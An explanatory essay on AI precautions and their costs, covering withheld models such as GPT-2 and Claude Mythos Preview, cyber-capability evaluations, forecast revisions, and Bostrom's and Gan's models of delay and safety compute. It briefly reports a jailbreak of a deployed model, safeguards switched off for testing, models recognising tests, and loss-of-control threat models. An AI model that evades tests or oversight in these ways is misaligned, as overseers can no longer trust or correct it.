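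But the state also lost time to prepare. Under SB 1047, outside audits would have started in January 2026, and auditors would have had a reason to train staff and develop methods well before then. Instead, Anthropic was still describing independent evaluation as immature in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticizes a rival plan from OpenAI, finding that most of what the plan needs to work has yet to be built. SB 1047 would also have required companies to be able to shut their models down. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that members of Congress proposed the same requirement in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

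Amodei worries that the first government measures are "at least a year out of step" with AI's progress. The FRONTIER Act's timetable suggests this could easily be true. If Congress passed the act in June 2027, the rules for licensing evaluators would be due 180 days later, in December, and evaluators would still need to get licences and start work. That would be too late for Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder, but about a year before Halstead's.

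Legislating early can cause problems, as the European Union's AI Act shows. The European Commission's 2021 draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, and legislators had to add them during negotiations. The act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit decisions, were due to apply in August 2026. But the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of these rules until as late as December 2027, and some until August 2028.

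This supports Amodei's warning about writing detailed rules too soon, but the delay did not affect the whole act. Its duties for general-purpose models, which include evaluating the most capable ones for serious risks, began to apply in August 2025. The European experience is therefore a better argument against rules that depend on unfinished standards than against early regulation in general. The FRONTIER Act could have the same problem, because it depends on evaluators the government has not yet licensed.

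Clark's fear of a backlash has proved partly right. The backlash may have delayed compulsory testing but did not make it politically impossible. Anthropic thought SB 1047 had attracted so much opposition partly because its supporters were slow to remove unnecessary burdens, and the Trump administration later tried to stop states from regulating AI at all. But California passed a weaker law within a year of SB 1047's veto, two other states followed, and by 2026 members of both parties were sponsoring rules stricter than these state laws.

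In 2024, California could have required shutdown plans, incident reports and audits, and waited for stronger evidence before adding a power to block releases. But SB 1047 combined these slow preparations with the ban on risky releases, much as Sencer combined making the swine flu vaccine with giving it to the public. Newsom could not approve one without the other, and his veto stopped both.

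## Withholding models and sounding warnings

An AI company does not need a law to hold back a model it considers dangerous or to warn the public about it. Both precautions cost much less than a secure data centre, but they can damage the company's credibility if the danger does not appear. Clark, who wrote about this in 2025, had helped OpenAI announce in 2019 that it would not release a language model called GPT-2.

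### GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and the largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. The company released a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

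OpenAI called this an experiment and admitted it was unsure whether the decision was right. It knew other researchers could reproduce the model, so it hoped only to limit how many did so at first and gain time for discussion. In May it adopted "staged release", which meant publishing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects of each.

| Date in 2019 | Largest version released | What had happened by then |
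|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | OpenAI had listed possible misuses |
| May | 355 million | Selected partners were getting the larger versions to study |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" |

The delay produced some useful research. Cornell researchers found that 72% of people in one survey group considered GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had selected the GPT-2 samples. Another research partner showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but considered the detector too unreliable to use alone. By November, other developers had released larger models, and OpenAI released the full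 GPT-2 mainly to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

The lack of misuse by November proves little, since most people still had no access to the strongest version. The years after the full release are better evidence. Clark (2024), in *Import AI 375*, concluded that every misuse on OpenAI's list eventually happened, but mostly with far better systems released much later, and with less serious effects than he had expected. The most disruptive use, mass-producing low-grade content to make money, was not on the list. OpenAI had imagined what a malicious organisation as skilled as itself might do, but few such organisations exist, and misuse spread only when companies built interfaces that anyone could use.

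The announcement also drew a largely negative reaction from academics who worked on language, according to Howard (2019) in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*. Many thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity. In a tweet collected by Packt Hub, the researcher Mark Riedl said that withholding GPT-2 made it look more impressive while stopping others from replicating the work.

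Clark thinks OpenAI should have run experiments to support each of its warnings, as it did for fake news articles. He also suspects that releasing GPT-2 immediately would have led to fewer copies, because some developers built their own versions to prove OpenAI wrong. That is hard to test, and one of his examples, a model called GROVER, is partly evidence against it, because OpenAI says GROVER's developers deliberately followed OpenAI's example of a staged release.

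Falling costs would have made the precaution ineffective anyway. Clark roughly estimates that training a model like GPT-2 cost $100,000 in 2019 and $500 five years later, which means the cost halved about every eight months.

Withholding GPT-2 led Clark to change his approach to policy, though he never quite calls the decision a mistake. He decided to promote a few ideas that would be good in any future instead of relying on one forecast, and he warned that governments rarely give back powers. He still supported one recommendation from the 2019 announcement, that governments should monitor AI's abilities and effects. The "no regret" list he published nine months later follows the same reasoning.

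### Claude Mythos Preview

Three of the people who signed the GPT-2 announcement, Clark, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, later helped found Anthropic. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic withheld its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. Anthropic had much better evidence for this decision than OpenAI had for withholding GPT-2. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos had already found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

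Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic feared the model would make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. The restriction was therefore meant to give defenders a head start, not to withhold the ability permanently.

At first about 50 organisations had access, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic gave up two months of general sales, promised up to $100 million in free use, and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

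By late May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Open-source maintainers, who are often volunteers, were much further behind, having patched 75 (14%) of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. This was partly because maintainers normally get 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. But some were so overloaded that they asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. At that point, extra people to write patches would have helped them more than a longer restriction on the model.

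The restriction also kept Mythos from most of the people who defend software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and health care. The company estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but only roughly 200 had access to Mythos by then.

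Some critics thought the danger was exaggerated, as they had with GPT-2. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compared the two cases and found "elements of a publicity stunt" in Anthropic's caution, but acknowledged that the caution might be justified. The Decoder reported that the security company AISLE had given eight other models the code containing one of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, and all eight detected it. Finding the flaw in that code is easier than finding it in a whole operating system, but the result suggests that Mythos was less exceptional at this work than the announcement implied.

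Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives the most careful answer. It separates finding a flaw from writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of the flaw. On about 15 tests, mostly of exploit writing, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months). The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. In May, 21 large organisations recorded a number of serious flaws 262% above their 2025 average, but they were also spending far more on the search. Mythos found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype and that wide access would force people to patch software much faster.

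### How long the head start lasted

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. A week later it released Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but sends risky requests to a weaker model. Anthropic admitted that this would also affect some legitimate scientific and security work.

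The company may have finished its safeguards that week. But anyone who had taken the 2 June warning seriously had reason to wonder what had changed, especially when the government blocked Fable three days after its release because of a jailbreak.

Other companies were not far behind. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated attack against a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the version of Mythos Preview that defenders used completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, did so in 3 of 10. By August, CAISI (2026), the American government's testing centre, had counted four publicly released models that had completed it, the best in 7 of 10 attempts. However, the testers had switched off those models' safeguards, which ordinary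 users cannot do as easily.

Open-weight models are more useful to attackers because anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, found that the best open-weight models trailed the strongest closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. If that gap held for Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between August and November 2026. AISI warned that the gap might not hold, because Mythos was such a large jump.

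The first results after that were mixed. Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, completed the simulated attack once in ten attempts, but on average it reached only step 17 of 32, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test on 41 known flaws, it never gained full control of the program, while the best models did so for about 20 of the flaws. But if the open-weight GLM 5.3 was about equal to Mythos 5 in August, according to rud.is, the gap was four months or less.

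Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that progress in open-weight models had already made the dispute moot. That conclusion was premature, since the best such model at the time reached only step 11 of the simulated attack on average. Even so, the restriction probably delayed attackers by months rather than years. A delay of that length helps an organisation a lot if it can patch its software in two weeks, but much less if it has no one to write the patch.

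Anthropic has shown no sign of regret. In October it turned the restriction into a standing programme with three levels of access for vetted security professionals, who can now use its strongest models with fewer safeguards.

### ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI took a milder precaution in July 2025 when it released ChatGPT Agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on its own computer. It treated the system as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this. But a month earlier it had forecast that its coming models would reach that level, and it wanted its safeguards working before then, much as Anthropic had with ASL-3 in May.

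Customers still got the product immediately. The burden fell mainly on biologists and chemists with legitimate questions, because OpenAI trained the system to refuse more requests and used automated monitors to catch dangerous answers. Nobody outside OpenAI can easily measure that burden. OpenAI apparently found the burden acceptable, since it applied the same classification to GPT-5 in August, again without definitive evidence.

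This precaution put little credibility at risk. OpenAI had said openly that it did not know whether the system was dangerous, so a later finding that it was harmless would not have contradicted the company's public statements. The GPT-2 announcement contained similar doubts, but people soon forgot them because withholding a model attracts much more attention than adding safeguards to it.

### Whether people stop listening after false alarms

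The false-alarm effect, or cry-wolf effect, is a drop in people's willingness to respond to a warning after earlier warnings have proved wrong. The best evidence comes from tornado warnings in the United States, because about three-quarters of them are false alarms and the rate varies from place to place.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false alarm records, controlling for other influences on casualties. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people than expected and injured 14% to 32% more. The study used real casualties rather than what people said they would do, but it did not observe whether people had ignored the warnings.

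*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a later study, points the other way. It surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Respondents' beliefs about how often warnings were wrong did not correlate with the actual rate in their county, which also did not predict whether they said they would take shelter. People cannot lose trust because of false alarms they have not noticed. But people may not act as they told a survey they would when the siren sounds, so the casualty figures deserve at least as much weight.

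*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment in which participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. Some received advice with many false alarms and others with few. Both very high and very low rates of false alarms led to worse decisions, and a slight reduction made no significant difference. Telling participants the probability of frost helped more, improving both their decisions and their willingness to follow the advice.

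Tornado warnings are frequent, and everyone knows within an hour or so whether they were right. Warnings about powerful AI concern something that has never happened, and they may take decades to be proved right or wrong, so a single prominent mistake could damage trust more than another false tornado warning would. The lesson about probabilities probably still applies, because a company that gives a 20% chance of a disaster has told people in advance that it probably won't happen.

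### AI 2027 and its changing dates

*AI 2027* is the best-known warning based on a short timeline. It follows a fictional American company whose AI becomes better than the best human programmers in March 2027 and then speeds up the company's research. By the end of that year the company has superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. In one ending the AI kills almost everyone; in the other, the company slows down and a small group of people keeps control.

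When the scenario appeared in April 2025, Kokotajlo's own median for AGI was 2028. By November he had moved it to about 2030, because progress had been somewhat slower than the scenario described. The group later reviewed its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been roughly 65% as fast as forecast. At the end of 2025, it published a new version of its model, in which the Automated Coder arrives around the end of 2029 on Kokotajlo's estimates and in the early 2030s on Lifland's.

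The dates then moved earlier again as AI coding systems improved. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. Kokotajlo's median was only eight months after the scenario's date for its superhuman programmer.

Critics had seized on the first change. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, suggested in November 2025 that a forecast called "AI 2027" needed a new name if its authors now expected 2030. The title invited this criticism, since many readers never saw the note about later medians. But it was too early to treat the delay as proof that the warning was wrong, because all of the forecast's main dates were still more than a year away.

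In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal raised a more technical objection. In one version of the group's original model, the length of the tasks AI could complete kept doubling, and each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, then all the doublings together take 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months. The model therefore predicted AI that could complete tasks of unlimited length in under four years, however short the tasks it could manage at the start. This would have been a flaw in the forecast even if the predicted date had turned out to be right. Lifland acknowledged some of the criticisms and revised the model.

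A date that passes without the event is much weaker evidence. Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that no Automated Coder would exist by November 2027. He gave about a 10% chance that none would exist by the end of April 2030, while Lifland gave that nearly 50%. If none exists by then, someone who had trusted the two equally should consider Lifland's forecast about five times as credible. That would not prove Kokotajlo's forecast unreasonable, but a forecaster who is surprised like this several times deserves less trust.

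A good forecaster should change a forecast when new evidence arrives. Changes that always go in the same direction are suspicious, because a forecaster who can predict the next revision should have made it already. The AI Futures Project's dates have moved both earlier and later. Sarma and colleagues note that individual forecasters sometimes move their dates later even though forecasts in general have moved earlier. They recommend using forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, as military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. *AI 2027* can be useful in that way even if its dates are wrong, although few of the people who argued about it read it as a planning exercise.

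### The charge of fear-mongering

David Sacks, then the Trump administration's top adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" in October 2025, in response to an essay by Clark. Sacks argued that the company frightened people to bring in regulation that would hold back its competitors. Daily Sabah reports that the charge spread widely in the industry and the administration, and that the French AI researcher Yann LeCun has made similar arguments. Gary Marcus instead suspects that the companies' talk of slowing down is marketing before they sell shares. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, objects that warnings about the future distract people from harm that AI is already doing through job losses and surveillance.

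Sacks's version of the charge fits Anthropic's proposals poorly, because the testing law the company proposed in June 2026 would exempt smaller companies and apply to Anthropic itself. Marcus's version is harder to dismiss, because calling a model too dangerous to release makes it sound worth paying for. But a warning can be both profitable and true. Outsiders can test a claim about what a model does now, as AISI and Epoch AI did with Mythos, but they cannot test a claim about what models will do in 2030, so the motives of the person making that claim matter more.

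Amodei rejects the label "prophet of doom". He says he has warned about job losses so that governments and businesses have the best chance to adapt. He also recalls how hard it was to persuade policymakers of AI's dangers before its abilities made those dangers evident. Staying silent would have made persuading policymakers even harder. If Anthropic had said nothing about Mythos, many software makers would have learned about this kind of hacking only when another company released a similar model, and Mozilla would have had less time to fix its 271 flaws.

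How likely a danger must be to justify a warning depends on how much a false alarm reduces the share of people who heed the next one. Suppose a danger would cause a loss of 100, and the 80% of people who heed a warning avoid their share of it. A correct warning then prevents a loss of 80. Suppose also that a false alarm reduces the share who heed the next warning to 70%, and that the next danger has an even chance of being real. The false alarm then causes an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 × 0.5 = 5, and a warning is worth giving if its chance of being right is above 5/85, or about 6%. If a false alarm instead halves the share who listen, to 40%, the expected loss is 20, and the chance has to be above 20%.

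These figures leave out what people spend responding to a false alarm. Including it would raise both thresholds. The figures are also based on the assumption that all warnings are equally dramatic. In 2025, Clark was worried about dramatic warnings of particular misuses, which are easy to remember and to prove wrong. A company can reduce the risk of being proved wrong by giving a probability and publishing the experiments behind it, but busy officials may overlook a careful estimate.

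## Calculating what delay costs and what it buys

Most precautions take money, time or credibility, but delaying superintelligence might also mean that people die who could have been saved. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and a superintelligence that people could control might cure the diseases that kill most of them. If the feared catastrophe was never going to happen, people who had supported a long delay would have far more to regret than wasted money. Several researchers have tried to calculate how long a delay would be justified despite these possible deaths.

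### Bostrom's break-even risk

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He considers only the interests of people alive now, although much of his earlier work was about future generations.

The simplest version of the calculation is a choice between building superintelligence immediately and never building it. Bostrom assumes that the average person has about 40 years left to live. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk at that level permanently, people would live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. Let x be the probability that building it kills everyone at once. Building it then raises life expectancy if

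(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400, which is about 97%.

In a reply to a reader, Bostrom called the figure of 1,400 years somewhat arbitrary. He said he wanted only to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high, because he had seen opponents of AI claim the opposite. He does not conclude that people should accept a 97% risk, and he says that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

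The 97% figure depends heavily on the size of the medical benefit. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

This result also assumes that a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as next year. Bostrom's later calculations discount future years by 3% a year. At that rate, a life expectancy of 40 years is worth about 18 years today and one of 1,400 years only about 33, so the break-even risk falls to 44%. If life after superintelligence were also twice as good, the break-even risk would rise to 72%.

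Few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. To allow for this, Bostrom uses a typical figure from health economics to value each additional year slightly less than the one before, which lowers the break-even risk from 72% to about 61%. This still assumes a high tolerance for risk, because the same formula implies that a person would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death to double the value of their remaining years.

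### How long to wait for safety work

People can also build superintelligence later, after more safety work. Bostrom assumes that this work reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion each year. Meanwhile, about 2.5% of the people now alive die each year and miss the benefits. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety work saves more people than die during that year.

Suppose the risk of a failed launch starts at 50% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting the first year lowers the risk by 5 percentage points. During that year 2.5% of people die, but half of them would have died in a failed launch anyway, so the loss from waiting is only about 1.25 points. Under these assumptions the best wait is 9.4 years, by which time the risk is about 19% and about a fifth of the people now alive have died.

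If the risk starts at 20%, the first year removes 2 points and costs about 2, so the best wait is only 8 months. In general, the best wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the starting risk, m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence, and r is the rate of safety progress, about 0.105 for a reduction of 10% a year. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch immediately.

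Each column of the table adds one assumption to those before it.

| Starting risk and yearly safety progress | Years of life only | With 3% discounting | With life twice as good | With aversion to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% risk, 10% progress | 8 months | 2.6 years | No wait | 1.1 years |
| 50% risk, 10% progress | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80% risk, 1% progress | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years |

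Discounting lengthens the wait because it reduces the value of centuries of extra life much more than the value of the next few decades. A better life after superintelligence shortens the wait because each year of delay then gives up more. Bostrom concludes that long delays are best only when the starting risk is very high and safety progress is neither negligible nor fast. But the last row shows how much the answer can depend on a discount rate that people choose for themselves.

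### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety work proceeds at a steady pace. Once AGI exists, researchers can study the real system under controlled conditions, rather than only its predecessors, and use it to help with their research. Bostrom expects this to produce a "safety windfall", followed by slower progress as researchers run out of easy problems.

In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and safety work reduces the risk by 5% a year until then. After AGI arrives, that rate rises to 70% a year for about four months and 25% for the following year, then returns to 5%. If the risk starts at 50%, the best choice is to pause for 1.3 years after AGI arrives, which is how long the faster progress lasts. The pause cuts the risk nearly in half, from about 39% to 20%. A pause of the same length before AGI would have cut the risk by only about 6%.

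This is the reasoning behind Bostrom's advice to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing AGI quickly and then being ready to pause before deploying it widely. By his calculation, developers in this scenario would do better to skip the five years before AGI if they could, launching after 1.3 years at a risk of about 26% instead of after 6.3 years at 20%.

The advice assumes that people can safely keep an AGI for a year or more without deploying it. But such a system could do harm inside the company that built it, spies could steal it, or competitors could catch up. Bostrom finds a pause most attractive when the leading developer uses up its lead, because the pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. He acknowledges that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is only a few months, so a pause of 1.3 years would probably require a law or an agreement.

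Bostrom also lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. If a pause comes too early, people may find it pointless and refuse to pause again, much the same backlash that Clark feared. An exemption for national security could move AI development into the military. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI may advance dangerously fast when the pause ends. A temporary pause could also become permanent.

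In another version, nobody knows the starting risk, but periodic tests give some information about it. If AGI is five years away, the tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduce the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. If AGI is available immediately, they shorten the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because developers can launch sooner when the results are good. Bostrom therefore prefers a policy that responds to evidence over a launch date chosen in advance. Such a policy is useful only if the people in charge are willing to wait when the results are bad.

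### Objections to Bostrom's model

Critics object most strongly to the exclusion of future generations. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's statement of this restriction "a kind of deniability clause", because it allows Bostrom to publish a case for rushing ahead and then say he was only exploring one point of view.

The restriction matters because a person is far more likely to die in a given year than the human species is to die out. Binder (2021) considers humanity as a whole in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. In Bostrom's summary, the rule there is to keep waiting as long as safety work improves the odds of success faster than other dangers threaten to end humanity first. If those dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and AI risk starts at 20% with safety work that cuts it by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 29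 years instead of 8 months, and the risk at launch is just under 1%. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and warned that selfish actors should be willing to accept more.

Even a modest concern for future people lengthens the waits Bostrom calculated. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader recalculated them for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait rose from 8 months to 11 years. These people's life expectancy would drop from 1,120 years to 1,008, but the risk of extinction at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%.

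Bostrom replied to critics on the forum that he thinks the restricted view may be one part of a better view and wanted to examine it separately, but does not endorse it as a complete account of ethics. He also argued that voters and governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. Another participant, habryka, answered that politicians would still regard worldwide infertility as a catastrophe, even if everyone alive had a happy life. This is a good reply because people can care much less about future generations than about themselves and still care a great deal whether there are any.

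Jan Kulveit objected that people want more than a long and pleasant life. They may also want their children to be happy, want the world to continue, or want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours a later launch, while concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one. He added that AI might help people understand the world better. He left concern for the world's continuation to a separate analysis, which he has not written.

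That omission is serious because Bostrom's simple model treats a 20% chance that everyone dies as exactly as bad as the certain death of 20% of people. Most people would probably consider the first much worse, since if everyone died, nobody would be left to continue anything they cared about.

Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority, though not of every person on Earth, since requiring that would amount to a ban on superintelligence. The surgery comparison makes the omission more noticeable, because patients normally decide for themselves. Bostrom replied to a similar criticism that people can analyse the tradeoffs without settling who should decide. Consent is also a problem for supporters of delay, since a dying patient who wanted to take the risk would have to wait too. Bostrom points out that old, ill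 or poor people generally have more to gain and less to lose from an early launch than young, comfortable people.

The medical benefits are another weak point. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the best wait in the case with a 20% risk and 10% progress would rise from 8 months to almost 11 years. Some readers complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely medicine is to extend life without superintelligence. He does calculate that the best pause would be longer if death rates fell sharply before launch. In reply to one reader, he said that progress against ageing had been slow but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. If so, people could get some of the benefit without taking the whole risk.

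Others objected that a few people could use AI to dominate everyone else permanently, which would be worse than extinction. *Nick Bostrom Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a short summary of the paper, makes the same criticism. It also predicts that promising medical results from AI will start a public debate about rushing ahead, and that elderly Western politicians will have a personal interest in that debate.

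### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk people should accept in exchange for economic growth. In his model, according to Bostrom's summary, AI raises growth but carries a constant risk of extinction each year, and a planner chooses how long to run the AI to maximize total welfare.

How long to run AI depends mainly on how quickly extra income loses its value. Suppose life at present incomes is worth 4, and AI doubles incomes every decade with a 10% chance of extinction each time. If every doubling adds 1 to the value of life, a planner should run AI for five decades and accept a 41% chance of extinction. Humanity would have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of surviving to a life worth 9, for an expected value of about 5.3, and a sixth decade would add nothing. If the first doubling adds 1 and each later one adds half as much as the one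 before, the planner should stop after one decade and accept a 10% chance of extinction.

Jones's planner tolerates much more risk if AI also reduces death rates, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption does. This helps explain why Bostrom's break-even risks are so high. They depend on the prospect of very long lives, and greater wealth alone would justify much less risk.

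### Dividing computing power

Jones and Bostrom treat AI development as something to start, stop or postpone. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, instead asks how a company should divide its computing power while development continues. The company in the model starts by using 50% of its computing power for research that makes AI more capable, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers.

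The model covers the period from when an Automated Coder exists to when AI outperforms top human experts. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Gan took both figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and they represent the project's judgment, not Gan's estimates from data. Gan also gives results for a 25% chance of catastrophe.

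A regulator wants to reduce the risk of catastrophe without imposing too much on customers or delaying AI by more than a year. In the main case, customers can lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months. If the company moves computing power from customers to safety research, mostly at the beginning, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%.

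These reductions look different, but in each case the extra safety work removes roughly half of the danger. Gan adds up the danger over the whole period as H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Lowering that chance from 75% to 51% reduces H from about 1.39 to 0.71, and H also falls by roughly half when the starting chance is 25%. Spending early works best because what researchers learn at the beginning provides protection for the rest of the period.

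The company could also take the computing power from capability research. That gives safety researchers more time before each new ability appears, but it exposes people to the existing models for longer. Customers also wait longer for better models and for the computing power that Gan assumes capability research will free up at the end.

The better source to draw on depends on how much of that computing power customers can eventually use. If they can use all of it, their share will rise to 95%, so delay would mean a large loss, and the computing power for safety work should come from customers. If they can use none of it, their share stays at 45%, and some should come from capability research too. The dividing line is 63.5%.

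This result depends on how the company divides its computing power at the start. Gan finds that capability research becomes the cheaper source if it begins with more than about 64% of the total. Anthropic's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, capability research should give up some computing power even if customers can use all that it frees. The choice makes little difference to safety in the main case, because the best rule Gan tested that also slows research lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than one additional percentage point.

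Gan also considers a regulator who must fix the shares before knowing how well safety research works. The regulator uses minimax regret, choosing the fixed rule with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best rule for someone who already knew. Among the possibilities Gan tested, committing early to constant shares does only slightly worse than that informed rule, so uncertainty about safety research is a weak reason to postpone a rule. The exception is safety work that also makes AI more capable, because it changes how much each rule costs and therefore which rules the regulator can afford.

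This kind of regret does not depend on timelines, because the 18 months begin when the Automated Coder arrives, whether in 2027 or 2050. People who disagree about the date could therefore agree in advance on a rule that takes effect when it arrives, although they would still have to agree on whether it had arrived.

### Whether extra time produces safety

Bostrom and Gan both assume that safety work steadily reduces the risk of catastrophe. Jones's basic model leaves out this effect, so stopping AI in it only avoids further danger. The results depend largely on how fast safety work reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. With a starting risk of 50% and no discounting, the best wait in Bostrom's model is zero if safety work reduces the risk by 1% a year, 9.4 years if it reduces it by 10%, and 3.9 years if it reduces it by 50%.

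Gan bases the rate on another judgment, that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. For that to hold, each month of ordinary safety work must reduce all later danger by about 8%, which compounds to 64% over a year. This rate is more than six times the one Bostrom calls moderate and close to the one he expects only in the first months after AGI arrives. Gan also assumes that half of this progress would continue without any computing power set aside for safety. If these assumptions are too optimistic, the estimated fall from 75% to 51% is too large.

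There is some evidence that time helps. Anthropic used the time after its first safety policy to build the ASL-3 safeguards, and its partners used the delay of Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws. They needed the model itself to find the flaws, which fits Bostrom's claim that people can achieve more once a powerful system exists.

But overloaded open-source maintainers gained much less from that delay. Independent evaluation of AI was also still immature almost two years after the veto of SB 1047. A delay does little to improve safety if nobody pays for the work that would use the time or has a reason to do it.

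Companies may also spend most of the extra time from a delay on work other than safety. In one week of 2026, according to Gan, safety work received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for research. Postponing a release does not change that share, and capability research can continue during the delay. Some safety research also speeds up capability research, because a method that makes a model more reliable can make it more useful. Gan's regulator avoids part of this problem by requiring the company to move computing power to safety, but an outsider would find it hard to tell the two kinds of research apart.

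The successes so far mostly concern hacking, theft and misuse, where people can count the flaws they have fixed or the requests they have blocked. The catastrophe Gan considers is a permanent loss of control over AI, and Bostrom's main concern is a misaligned superintelligence. Progress against these dangers is much harder to observe, especially when models can recognise tests. A year's delay might reduce these dangers a great deal or hardly at all, and we cannot tell which from the experience with software flaws.

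## The decisions of 2026 to slow down

No leading AI company agreed to the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in its March 2023 open letter. But in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, which had the strongest models, each postponed some training for safety reasons, and the heads of both companies called for the whole industry to slow down.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei argues that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because developers would have had no good use for the time. Models then could not act coherently on their own or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. Studying them to learn how to control later systems would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from.

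### Who would have regretted a pause in 2023

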